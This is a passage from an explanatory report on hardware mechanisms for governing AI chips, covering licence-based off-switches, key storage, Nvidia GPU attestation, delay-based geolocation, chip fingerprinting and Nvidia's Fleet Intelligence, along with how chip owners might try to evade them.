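*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a switch whose parts can be put to the same test. The chip generates a nonce, and the authority signs a licence for that nonce. The chip checks the signature with a built-in public key and, if it is valid, adds to a stored allowance. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and when the allowance reaches zero, a gate blocks work that the chip needs.

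An owner who could replace the public key could sign their own licences, and one who could disable the signature check wouldn't need to.

The nonce stops the company from using one licence forever. Whoever checks a message has to supply the nonce, so this time it must come from the chip, and the chip needs a source that the owner can't control. One option is a random number generator, but its numbers must be long enough that new ones don't match old ones. Suppose a chip has received a licence every day for five years, and the company has kept all 1,826. A 16-bit nonce has only 65,536 possible values, so about one new nonce in 36 would match an old licence, and the company could keep asking for nonces until one did. With 128 bits, it would never find a match in practice. The generator must also keep working, because if the company could make it repeat a number, the old licence would work again.

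The other option is a monotonic counter, which gives each request the next number. Petrie estimates that 2,000 antifuse bits would be enough for daily licences over five years, with the chip using one bit per licence. Writing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the circuit. If the company could cut off that voltage, the counter would not advance and the last licence would remain valid, unless the chip confirmed the write before accepting the licence.

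The allowance has to be in the root because an owner who could edit it would give the chip as much as they wanted. It doesn't have to survive a power cut, because in Petrie's design it starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so the owner loses any remaining allowance. A reporting chip's usage total needs permanent memory because the owner gains if it is erased.

Without the gate, the chip could detect that it had no valid licence and keep working. The gate also has to be in a part of the chip that useful work can't avoid using. If the company could rewrite its programs to use only parts of the chip without a gate, the switch would fail even if every licence check was correct.

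Two more parts may be necessary, depending on what the system has to guarantee. A random nonce doesn't identify the chip that produced it. If the authority wanted to refuse licences for 500 smuggled chips, the company could submit their nonces as if they came from chips in its own building. To prevent this, the licence can include a serial number, and the chip can check that it matches its own, which must be impossible to rewrite but doesn't have to be secret.

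A guarantee measured in days, like the sample one for the off-switch, needs a clock as well as a count of operations, because an allowance of operations that lasts 30 days at full speed lasts 60 at half speed. The regulator can express the guarantee in operations instead, or the designer can add a clock, which would have to be protected against an owner who tried to slow it. O'Gara and colleagues mention that an owner might slow it by altering the surrounding conditions or the power supply.

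### Keeping a secret and preventing changes

A reporting chip has to protect a secret, but Petrie's off-switch only has to prevent changes. The company could photograph every transistor and measure the chip's power use for a year without learning anything that would help it forge a licence.

Stealing a device key and altering a chip's circuits can both be expensive. But a stolen key works on any computer, while a company has to defeat a sound off-switch by altering the circuits of every chip it wants to use, and may ruin some of them.

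The advantage disappears if the designer puts a secret back in. Petrie suggests adding some licence checks based on a shared secret key, in case quantum computers break the usual signature schemes. The chip would then have to keep that key secret, as a reporting chip must. The authority's own rules could also make the system depend on a secret. If it renews licences only for chips that prove their location, the company can extract the device key from a smuggled chip, have a computer in the approved building use the key to answer the location checks, and forward the new licence abroad.

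A reporting chip that detects tampering can erase its device key, and from then on it can't produce a believable report. A chip whose off-switch holds only public information has no key to erase, so it needs another way to disable itself.

### What can stay outside the root

The network can stay outside the part that must not be alterable. El Defrawy and colleagues let the attacker control all communication, and Petrie treats everything that carries nonces and licences to and from the switch as untrusted. If the company alters a message, the signature check fails. If it blocks messages, a chip that has to report misses a report, which the regulator can follow up, and a chip that needs a licence eventually stops.

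The operating system, the drivers and the AI software can also stay outside the unalterable part, provided they can't write to the meter or bypass the gate. The chip's certificates can stay outside too, because the manufacturer's signature protects them wherever the company stores them.

Whether the firmware must be unalterable depends on the mechanism. A reporting chip can run any firmware if the root measures it first and protects the key and the meter. An off-switch built entirely from circuits can also tolerate changed firmware. If firmware checks the licence or operates the gate, the chip needs secure boot and protection against older versions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the usual way to block older versions, in which the chip compares the firmware's version number with a minimum stored in secure memory.

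A malicious verifier, though outside the chip, could keep it busy with constant requests. *A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* accepts this risk and assumes the verifier is honest. An operator who rents out AI chips would probably want a limit on how often the regulator can make requests.

### Where to store each part

Designers can store these items in several ways, which differ in who can write the contents, who can read them, and whether anyone can replace them later.

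| Storage | Who can write it | Who can read it | Can anyone replace the contents? | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | The designer, before manufacture | Often any code on the chip, unless the designer blocks it | No | First code |
| Hardwired key | The designer, before manufacture | Anyone who studies the circuit | No | Authority's public key |
| Fuse or antifuse | The factory, or the chip itself if the designer allows it | Connected circuits, and possibly a laboratory | No, but unused bits can still change | Serial number, device key, counters |
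| PUF | The factory, when it sets up the key | The root, while the chip has power | Yes, by setting up a new key | Device key |
| Battery-backed memory | The root, at any time | The root | Yes, and the root can erase them quickly | Device key on a tamper-responsive chip |
| Protected flash memory | The root, at any time | The root | Yes | Usage total |

The factory makes boot ROM and hardwired keys with the same patterned plates, called masks, as the rest of the circuit. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a guide to building the scheme, counts code in this ROM as hardware because nobody can change it after manufacture. Every chip made from one set of masks has the same ROM contents and hardwired keys, so both are poor places for a device key. They suit the authority's public key, and Petrie prefers them to antifuses because nobody can load the wrong key after manufacture, by accident or on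 purpose. But Petrie also recommends using different keys for different batches, to limit the damage if a thief steals one. With hardwired keys, that means changing a mask for each batch, or building in several keys and using fuses to select one.

A fuse is a thin link that a strong current breaks. An antifuse starts as an insulator, and a high voltage makes it conduct. Neither change can be reversed, which is ideal for a counter but doesn't fully protect other values. If writing turns a 0 into a 1, an attacker who can reach the writing circuit can change 0101 into 0111 or 1101, though not into 0100. The factory should therefore disable further writing once it has stored a key or serial number.

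The factory also has to decide where the device key's secret comes from. The Trusted Computing Group allows the manufacturer, or even the owner, to know it. In the regulated fleet, an owner who knew the device keys could forge every report. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own key, because a factory that generates keys elsewhere has to copy them in and then delete the originals, and the regulator can't be sure that the factory deleted them. Linaro, which develops software for Arm processors, says the secret should not be rewritable, since changing it would disrupt attestation and access to stored data.

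A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key. One common type uses ordinary memory cells, each of which settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Tiny manufacturing variations make most cells settle the same way each time. The pattern differs from chip to chip, and the cells hold nothing to read while the power is off.

Some cells are unreliable, so the chip has to correct errors. In a simple scheme, the factory picks a key and assigns 15 cells to each bit of the key. It then records which cells' values the chip must flip so that all 15 match that bit. Each time the chip starts, it reads the cells, makes the flips and takes the majority value in each group of 15 as the key bit. The record of flips, known as helper data, can be public because it doesn't reveal the key if the cells are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

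If each cell gives the wrong value one time in ten, a 256-bit key comes out wrong in just under 1% of starts. Restarting the whole fleet would leave about 860 chips without the correct keys until another attempt succeeded. With 25 cells per bit, that falls to about four chips. Real products use more efficient error-correcting codes but face the same trade-off between space and reliability.

The factory can replace a PUF's key by choosing a new key and recording new helper data. Anyone who kept the old helper data could still recreate the old key on that chip, so the regulator should also cancel the old certificate. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a PUF made from memory cells does not protect the rest of the chip from tampering, unlike designs that derive the key from an enclosure around the chip.

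Battery-backed memory is the easiest to erase when a sensor detects an attack, but an ordinary power failure also erases it. The battery therefore has to work during shipping and storage as well as in the data centre. If 0.5% of the batteries in the fleet failed each year, 500 chips that nobody had tampered with would lose their identities annually.

### Repairing a root that nobody can change

Stronger protection against changes makes mistakes harder to correct. NIST's draft firmware guidelines allow a root of trust either to be immutable or to accept changes after checking that they are authentic.

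The Trusted Computing Group gives DICE designers the same choice. An updatable engine may change only through a secure process that its manufacturer controls. But DICE measures the firmware and not itself, so updating the engine normally leaves the CDI unchanged. The regulator would receive the same valid signatures before and after the update. Anyone relying on the reports would therefore have to trust the manufacturer's update process for as long as the chips were in use.

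Making the root updatable doesn't remove the fixed part either, because the code and key that check each update must not change without permission.

NIST notes that if a device can replace the public key it uses to check firmware, it can recover after somebody steals the matching private key. The same ability gives an attacker another way to compromise the device. For devices with fixed keys, NIST encourages designers to plan from the start for the theft of the private key.

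Even a root with no bugs can become outdated. A chip that leaves the factory with only one signature scheme in its circuits will have no safe way to check licences if somebody breaks that scheme. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of licence check on each chip, using different cryptography, with some designed to resist quantum computers. This makes the root larger, but an attacker would have to defeat several kinds of check.

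The best argument for a small root is that people can examine it thoroughly before it becomes permanent. El Defrawy and colleagues could inspect their 487 lines by hand, and they also used software tools to check for key leaks and memory errors. If careful programmers leave, on average, one serious flaw in every 10,000 lines, scattered at random, a root of 500 lines has about a 95% chance of containing none, compared with less than 1% for a root of 50,000 lines.

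A sensible design for the fleet would therefore put very little in permanent code, perhaps just enough to measure the next stage, check its signature and version number, and lock away the device key. Complicated jobs, such as communicating with the regulator or combining usage reports from many chips, would go into firmware that the manufacturer could repair. If the parties didn't want the manufacturer alone to control updates, the chip could require several signatures on each one. Petrie and Aarne propose this for flexHEG, where updates would need approval from enough of the stakeholders named in advance.

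If the permanent code turned out to have a serious flaw, the only complete repair would be to replace the chips. Replacing a fleet of 100,000 chips at $25,000 each would cost $2.5 billion, so the buyer can justify spending a lot on checking the code before the factory makes the masks.

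## Measuring and reporting in current AI chips

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already measure their own firmware and sign reports about it. Nvidia introduced this with the H100 to support confidential computing, so that a cloud customer could check a GPU before sending it private data. The company has published only an outline of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They modified the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, then compared the records with Nvidia's patents and a forum post by one of its engineers.

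### How an H100 starts

An H100 contains several small processors that do no AI calculations. They start in this order:

1. Some boards carry an external root of trust, a separate security chip from the manufacturer Microchip. It checks the firmware of the next processor in line.
2. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first inside the GPU. Its boot ROM checks the same firmware again, so a board without the external chip still gets one check.
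3. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and takes commands from the driver, which also supplies its firmware in two pieces. The FSP copies the first piece, checks Nvidia's signature on it and lets it run. That piece then copies and checks the second.
4. SEC2, another security processor, starts last. It appears to produce the attestation report, and it also checks or decrypts data arriving from the main processor.

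The copying in the third step stops the company from swapping the firmware between the check and the start. Nvidia can repair the GSP's firmware with a driver update, but the boot ROMs and the fused key are permanent.

The evidence on SEC2 is less certain than the rest. Nvidia said in a conference talk that the FSP performed attestation, but its patents describe SEC2 doing it. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who has to trust both. But an auditor of the root would need to know which processor's code can read the device key.

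### From the fused key to a signed report

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a device key into each GPU's fuses. The GPU combines the fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, much as DICE does. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which the GPU uses instead of the device key to sign its reports.

When new firmware changes the attestation key, the chip certifies the new key itself, so Nvidia doesn't have to issue another certificate. A valid certificate therefore shows that the report came from a genuine Nvidia GPU, but the verifier has to check the measurements to learn whether the firmware is acceptable.

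Five certificates connect the report to Nvidia:

| Certificate | Signed with | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia's root key | Its own stored copy |
| Model | Nvidia's root key | The driver |
| Provisioner | The model key | The driver |
| Device identity | The provisioner key | The GPU |
| Attestation | The GPU's device key | The GPU |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy. Otherwise the company could install a driver that supplies a false root and a chain of false certificates beneath it.

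The verifier next checks an online Nvidia service to see whether any of the certificates have been revoked. Revocation protects against a stolen key only if Nvidia knows about the theft. If Nvidia learned that a thief had extracted the key of chip 41,207, it could revoke that chip's certificate and leave the others valid. Revoking the model certificate would disqualify every GPU whose certificate depends on it.

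If the certificates pass, the verifier requests the report and supplies a nonce, which is 32 bytes long in Intel's attestation service for Nvidia GPUs. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. It also gives the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed lists of the correct hashes for those versions and fails the GPU if any record doesn't match.

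Checking the whole fleet would take 6.4 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer could finish in seconds. An old VBIOS with a known flaw still matches the reference list for its version, so the GPU passes unless Nvidia has withdrawn that list. The regulator would therefore also need to set its own minimum version.

Nvidia makes the GPU, issues the certificates, decides which to revoke and publishes the correct hashes. A verifier can compare the GPU's reported hashes with the correct ones on its own computer, but it still relies on Nvidia for both. The US Commerce Department may accept this, but a rival state that relied on the same reports under a treaty would have to trust an American company not to approve special firmware for American data centres.

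### What the report can show a regulator

The chain is most useful for counting chips. The regulator can send each of the 100,000 chips a different nonce and check that 100,000 different device certificates come back. Photographs and serial numbers are weaker evidence. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels to deceive inspectors. A replica like that couldn't sign the nonce. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using serial numbers only for a first screening, followed by attestation from a chip that is switched on.

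The regulator can also see which chips run outdated firmware. But the 64 records cover only firmware and settings, so they don't show which AI model the company trained last week.

In confidential computing, the customer's software runs on the main processor in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system. The main processor attests to what it loaded. Intel notes that trust in the GPU depends on this environment and recommends attesting both processors together. The arrangement works because the customer chooses the software and the machine's operator is the suspected attacker.

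In the regulated fleet, the company is both customer and operator. It could load a forbidden training program into its own virtual machine, and the GPU would still pass every check. To prevent this, the regulator would have to approve the software in the virtual machine and also verify the main processor's attestation. The guarantee would then also depend on the main processor's keys, and in 2025 the TEE.fail attack extracted such keys from server processors.

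Requiring confidential mode also slows the chips down. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads with the protection on and off, on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. With the protection on, answering users' queries was about 1 to 3% slower with well-configured software and 30 to 40% slower with standard software. Training was 10 to 13% slower. If the same loss applied across 100,000 chips, a company would lose the computing power of 10,000 to 13,000 of them.

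### What Nvidia's threat model leaves out

Nvidia designed confidential computing to withstand an operator who controls the server's software, reads the traffic between the main processor and the GPU, or installs different firmware. Gu and colleagues write that it doesn't guarantee availability or protect against sophisticated physical attacks.

Because availability isn't guaranteed, the operator can always switch the GPU off or stop it from communicating. A cloud customer then loses some service but can switch providers. A regulator can't tell whether a chip that stops reporting is broken, unplugged or in another country, so it needs a rule for missing reports.

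Physical attacks include opening the GPU's package to probe its internal connections. Gu and colleagues explain that this is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The risk of destroying the chip gives some protection even against its owner, because a company that wants to smuggle a GPU and use its key to make it appear to be still in place needs both the key and a working GPU. But the company can practise on chips it is willing to lose, and once it has a method that leaves the GPU intact, the protections designed for this threat model aren't meant to stop it.

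The regulator can limit the damage from stolen keys by listing the identities of the chips, say 100,000 of them, and requiring exactly one reply from each. Each stolen key then makes the regulator lose track of only one chip. If the verifier instead accepts a report from any genuine Nvidia GPU, someone with one stolen key can fool it any number of times.

### What remains undocumented, and what changed with Blackwell

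Nvidia has published little about how the H100's security processors divide their work, and most of their firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues could not see how the GSP hands over to SEC2 because the handover happens entirely inside the GPU.

The researchers did test the firewall that is supposed to hide the GPU's control registers from the server in confidential mode. They read the whole 16-megabyte range four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned some other value. Nvidia has not publicly documented what each register does, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 1,042 are dangerous. The researchers asked Nvidia to explain why these registers need to be accessible.

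The researchers also found that the driver encrypts its commands to the GSP but leaves most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable. An attacker who changed that data might reorder, repeat or drop commands without reading them. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. The findings don't break the attestation key, but they show that outside researchers can still find faults in parts of the system that pass attestation.

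The tests used one H100 at a time because confidential mode on that server did not support several GPUs together. Asad and Grunseid ran confidential mode across all eight GPUs in their server of Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips, with encrypted links between them. This matters for governance because large training runs use many GPUs. But Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and did not test whether the protection works.

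Blackwell also changed the boot order. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's code that SEC2 can now start the GSP, which the FSP did on the H100. They think Nvidia is moving early security work into SEC2. An auditor who had approved the H100's root of trust would therefore have to examine Blackwell's separately.

### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Chipmakers can avoid some of this secrecy by using a root of trust whose design is public. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started, is a block of circuits and firmware that designers can build into a larger chip, such as a GPU. It measures the first firmware, derives keys as DICE does and signs attestations. OpenTitan, which Google started and the non-profit lowRISC maintains, is closer to a complete security chip. It can sit beside a processor on the circuit board, as Microchip's security chip does beside an H100, or designers can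 build a version of it into the processor.

Caliptra and OpenTitan suit different jobs. Caliptra does little beyond identity and measurement, which keeps it fairly small and lets several manufacturers share it. If AMD and Nvidia both used it, a regulator could examine one root of trust instead of two and receive reports in a similar form. OpenTitan stores keys, runs its own programs and has more defences against physical attack, including an alert system that can wipe secrets when it detects tampering. It is therefore the better starting point for a mechanism that has to resist tampering by the chip's owner, but there is more of it to examine.

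Neither would make the rest of the GPU open to inspection. A Caliptra block could correctly report the hash of a GPU's firmware while the firmware stayed secret. Caliptra also has no meter for AI work, so a designer would have to add one. Anyone can read the published design, but confirming that a factory built the chip from it takes separate tests.

### Measuring distance by delay

An attestation doesn't include the chip's location, but a landmark server can time the chip's reply and calculate the maximum possible distance between them.

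Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance. In general,

r = ½ × t × v,

where t is the round-trip time, v is the speed of the signal and r is the greatest possible distance. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured 0.79 milliseconds between a rented B200's server and the nearest landmark. Half of 0.79, multiplied by 200, is 79, so the server was within 79 km. Measurements from 168 landmarks together put it within 44 km of the advertised data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations the authors tried.

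The result is much worse when the landmarks are far away. Alpay and Alpay initially used 30 landmarks for a machine in Sofia, and the tightest limit was 3,168 km. They could rule out Sydney and New York but not Reykjavik.

An owner can delay the signal but can't make it travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is near, while a slow one shows very little, because a nearby chip on a congested network also replies slowly. The regulator should require chips to reply within a set time and investigate those that don't. For chips in Kuala Lumpur, the limit might be 5 milliseconds, which corresponds to a distance of 500 km. A chip moved to the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 1,900 km away, would need about 19 milliseconds. The same limit couldn't show whether a chip in Singapore had been moved across the strait into Malaysia.

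The distance that a reply time guarantees depends on the signal speed used in the formula. A microwave link carries signals at nearly the speed of light in empty space, about 300 km a millisecond. If the owner could build one, a reply in 0.79 milliseconds guarantees only that the chip is within 118 km. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre could also make a distant chip look closer. This would work only if the regulator had assumed the slower speeds and indirect routes of the ordinary internet instead of the physical limit.

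The chip also needs time to sign. Suppose signing normally takes 10 milliseconds and the regulator subtracts that from every measurement. If the owner makes the chip sign in 8 milliseconds, the chip can be another 200 km away without the regulator detecting it. The regulator could avoid this problem by not subtracting the signing time, but that would add 1,000 km to every distance limit.

For a full-scale system, Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. Even if the full cost of the servers were divided among the 100,000-chip fleet alone, it would be $25 to $125 per chip each year. They also point out that a chip can't respond while it is in a crate. If someone diverted a shipment on its way to the data centre, the location system would have nothing to report until the chips failed to appear.

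### Recognising a chip by its physical fingerprint

To protect delay checks against copied keys, two papers from 2026 identify each chip by physical differences that are harder to copy.

Tee and Happel fingerprint a GPU by making its processing units race to increase a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units reach the counter, and that order is the fingerprint. The regulator records fingerprints before the sale and asks for them again later. A number called a seed changes which parts of the GPU take part and how long they wait, so the owner can't reuse an old recording to answer a new challenge.

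The experiment covered 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, with ten runs per GPU on each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the register and two as the test. A single test run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two test runs raised accuracy to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval reaching down to 98.5%.

Those figures are for picking out one chip among 24. Even if they held for 100,000 chips, a 1.2% error rate would mean 1,200 misidentified chips in each round of checks. At the lower end of the interval for paired runs, 1,500 would be misidentified, more than the 1,000 that could leave unnoticed under the sample guarantee. More runs per chip might reduce the errors, as Tee and Happel suggest. They still have to test whether a fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes and years of use.

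For now, this fingerprint is better evidence of a chip's identity than of its location. It is hard to combine with a delay check because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of up to 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise that their method is secure only if nobody can speed up the calculation or simulate the chip.

Alpay and Alpay measure how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of its memory. The pattern hardly changed during six hours at full load. A simple classifier assigned all 358 units from two GPUs to the correct one, but the GPUs were different products, with 170 and 188 units, so a verifier could have told them apart by counting. The paper relies on earlier research by others for evidence that the method can separate two chips of the same model.

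The paper argues that its fingerprint also stops an owner from relaying the check to a chip elsewhere. The B200 test doesn't establish this, because the landmarks timed replies from an open network port on the server while a separate program measured the GPU. A dishonest owner could have a server in the approved building answer the landmarks and pass the GPU's work to a chip in another country. To rule this out, the fingerprint would have to be part of the reply that the landmark times. Alpay and Alpay claim the guarantee only for cooperative hosts and say it is not tamper-proof.

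### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Companies outside the United States will have to use a simpler system, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the health of GPUs, and added that its chips contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026. By early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

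On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing, known as "neoclouds". They must use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have, and where, for audits by the Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

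The customer installs a program, called an agent, on each server to collect data such as temperature, power use and GPU utilization and send it to Nvidia. Once a day, or on request, the agent also obtains signed measurements from the GPU, which Nvidia's attestation service checks against the reference values. Fleet Intelligence offers this check only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The H100 and H200 can sign attestations for confidential computing, but they supply only monitoring data to Fleet Intelligence. If the new requirement covers these chips, an auditor using Fleet Intelligence alone will have no cryptographic proof that they are genuine.

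How the software establishes a machine's location is less clear. An Nvidia official said in 2025 that it would estimate location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. PC Guide, relaying a Reuters report, described the accuracy as similar to looking up an internet address, which usually gives the right country but often the wrong city. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, however, customers assign their own machines to "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, so a company could label a server in one country as being in another. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained how audits will verify location. Until it does, auditors should treat the zone as the customer's own statement.

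The operator also controls the agent. According to Nvidia's manual, *Usage*, an administrator can stop the agent or remove its enrolment with a single command. This is normal for an optional monitoring tool, but a regulator would have to treat missing data as grounds for an inspection. Otherwise, the operator could avoid the system by uninstalling the agent.

### Why a genuine chip can come with false usage data

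Suppose the company uses 1,000 Blackwell GPUs at 95% of capacity for a forbidden training run. It replaces the agent with a modified version that reports 20%, which isn't hard because Nvidia has published the agent's source code. Despite the false usage figures, the GPUs pass the daily integrity check because they are genuine, their firmware is approved and they are in the right building.

The GPU signs the integrity evidence with a key that the company can't easily reach, but the agent sends the usage figures with a login token stored on the company's server. That token identifies the account that sent the figures but doesn't prove that a GPU produced them. Publishing the source code lets honest customers see what the agent collects, but it doesn't prove that a dishonest customer is running the published version.

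For a regulator to verify how much work a GPU has done, the GPU would have to count that work in a meter inside the root of trust and sign the count together with the regulator's nonce. The H100's attestation report includes no such count. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia disables the usual tools for profiling GPU programs in confidential mode to stop them leaking protected data, which makes workarounds harder. A regulator who wanted both confidentiality and usage figures would need Nvidia to build a meter that released only a total.

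The building's electricity meter gives a rough check that doesn't rely on the agent. A thousand H100s draw up to 700 kilowatts at full load and far less when idle, so the meter could reveal that a company had reported busy chips as idle. But it can't show whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

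## Switching chips off with licences and gates

If a regulator learns that 500 of the 100,000 chips have gone to an unknown building, it can send them a command to stop. Smugglers can keep the chips working by disconnecting them from the internet and storing them in a room that radio signals can't enter, so that the command never reaches them. Cryptography can't ensure delivery, though it can stop people from forging commands.

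### Permission that runs out

Most off-switch designs let a chip work only while it has a licence, and make the licence expire. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the control that stops a train when the driver lets go. If smugglers disconnect a chip from the outside world, it can't get new licences and stops working when its current one expires. The authority doesn't have to find the chip or send it anything to stop it.

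The drawback is that a communication failure can now stop lawful chips. Suppose licences last 30 days and the company spreads its renewals evenly over the month. If each chip renews only on its last day, a three-day failure of the authority's servers stops 10,000 chips. Renewing ten days early would prevent this, but a thief who steals a chip just after an early renewal would get 40 days of use instead of 30. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with new ones delivered by satellite link or hand-carried storage device in an emergency.

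### Licensing through firmware

As O'Gara and colleagues summarise it, a 2024 report from RAND, a US research organisation, divided licensing into three parts. A licence sets how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttling action limits the chip when the allowance runs out. Intel already sells a similar system, On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock features of a processor they own.

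Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that gives the number of clock cycles allowed, the identity of the chip and a licence number. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.41 billion cycles a second, the speed of Nvidia's older A100, would use that up in 8.2 days. The chip handles licences as follows:

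1. After secure boot, the firmware looks in its memory for a licence. It checks that the signature is valid, the identity matches the chip's own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and the allowance is reasonable (a negative one is not).
2. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
3. If a licence passes, the chip records its number as used and adds the cycles to its allowance.
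4. The chip subtracts cycles as it works. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

The licensing scheme depends on secure boot. The firmware file contains the authority's public key, and only the manufacturer's signature on the file protects that key. Anyone who can load different firmware can replace the key or leave out the licence check. The manufacturer's signing key can therefore be used to unlock the chips, just as the authority's key can. Petrie warns that an attacker might steal the manufacturer's key or recruit an employee to add a back door.

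Older firmware is a more immediate problem, because chips already in use can run versions that the manufacturer signed before licensing existed. To block these versions, the owner has to install the update and raise the minimum version number the chip will accept. The chip's attestation should include that number so the regulator can check it. Owners who plan to smuggle their chips have no reason to cooperate. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of keeping the warranty or of getting easier approval for future purchases.

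The chip also needs somewhere to record the licences it has used. With ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the contents, use a licence, and then restore the copy to use the licence again. Fuses prevent this, but Petrie guesses that current chips have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If a chip has 100 and uses one per licence, each licence has to last at least 18 days to cover five years. In this design, the chip also loses its remaining allowance whenever the power goes off, so it needs a new licence after each restart. A chip that restarts 20 times a year would use up all 100 bits on restarts in five years.

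One solution is to keep the allowance in permanent memory that the owner can't write to. Another is for the chip to request a licence with a fresh nonce at each start, which removes the need for a record of old licences. The nonce also stops the owner from stockpiling licences. With the numbered licences, an owner who had saved ten of the 8.2-day files could keep a chip running for 82 days after the authority stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes issuing more only when the chip attests that it has used the earlier ones. But then the off-switch depends on keeping the device key secret, which the basic design doesn't require.

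In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six months, so existing chips could have licensing within a year. The estimate relied partly on an Nvidia document saying that the H100 has secure boot and protection against older firmware. The document attributes both features to the CEC, the Microchip security chip on the circuit board, so it doesn't show that the GPU itself has a protected counter, which would be harder for the owner to reach.

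### What to count and what to limit

The RAND report listed many things a chip could count, including time, energy, arithmetic operations and data sent to memory or to other chips. The choice matters because owners can change their workloads to avoid being counted. If a meter counts only floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers with fractional parts, an owner can switch to a model that uses whole numbers, which AI chips also multiply quickly. Data sent between chips is a good sign of a large training run, but counting only that would miss work done on a single chip.

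Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use, whatever program is running. A cycle counter can't distinguish training from answering customers' questions, but that doesn't matter if the authority only wants to permit or forbid use of the chip, and not having to distinguish them keeps the firmware simple. Petrie thinks the change would probably be easier to make than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some GPUs in 2021, because that limit had to distinguish between types of work.

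Using several meters makes tampering harder. If the cycle counter records one hour of work and the energy meter records a full day at maximum power, somebody has probably interfered with one of them. The chip must then respond, for example by discarding the remaining allowance. The designer has to leave a margin for ordinary differences between meters, or honest owners will lose their allowances too.

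Throttling can stop the whole chip, slow it down, or restrict one part of it, such as its access to memory. O'Gara and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how owners might get round such limits on current chips.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

In the firmware design, a single check protects the whole chip, so an attacker who gets past it once can use everything. Petrie's 2025 design for an embedded off-switch instead puts thousands of separate checks in the circuits. Each "security block" generates its own random nonce and has the authority's public key built into its wiring. It starts with an allowance of zero and controls a gate.

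The gate does a small job that the chip needs. For example, a block might direct packets of data to the left if the first bit of their address is 0 and to the right if it is 1. Without a licence, the block stops routing packets, and calculations that depend on them fail. An attacker can't simply cut the block out, because the chip would lose the routing. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces, the owner passes them to the authority, and the controller returns the signed licences to the blocks. Each block checks its own licence, so nobody has to trust the controller.

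The blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking one common type of signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would contain

40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The harder part may be fitting the blocks among circuits whose signals have to arrive at precise times. Petrie suggests placing them where the timing is less tight, but acknowledges that they could complicate the layout.

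Petrie also estimates the chance that a new nonce will match one for which somebody already holds a licence. The estimate assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years:

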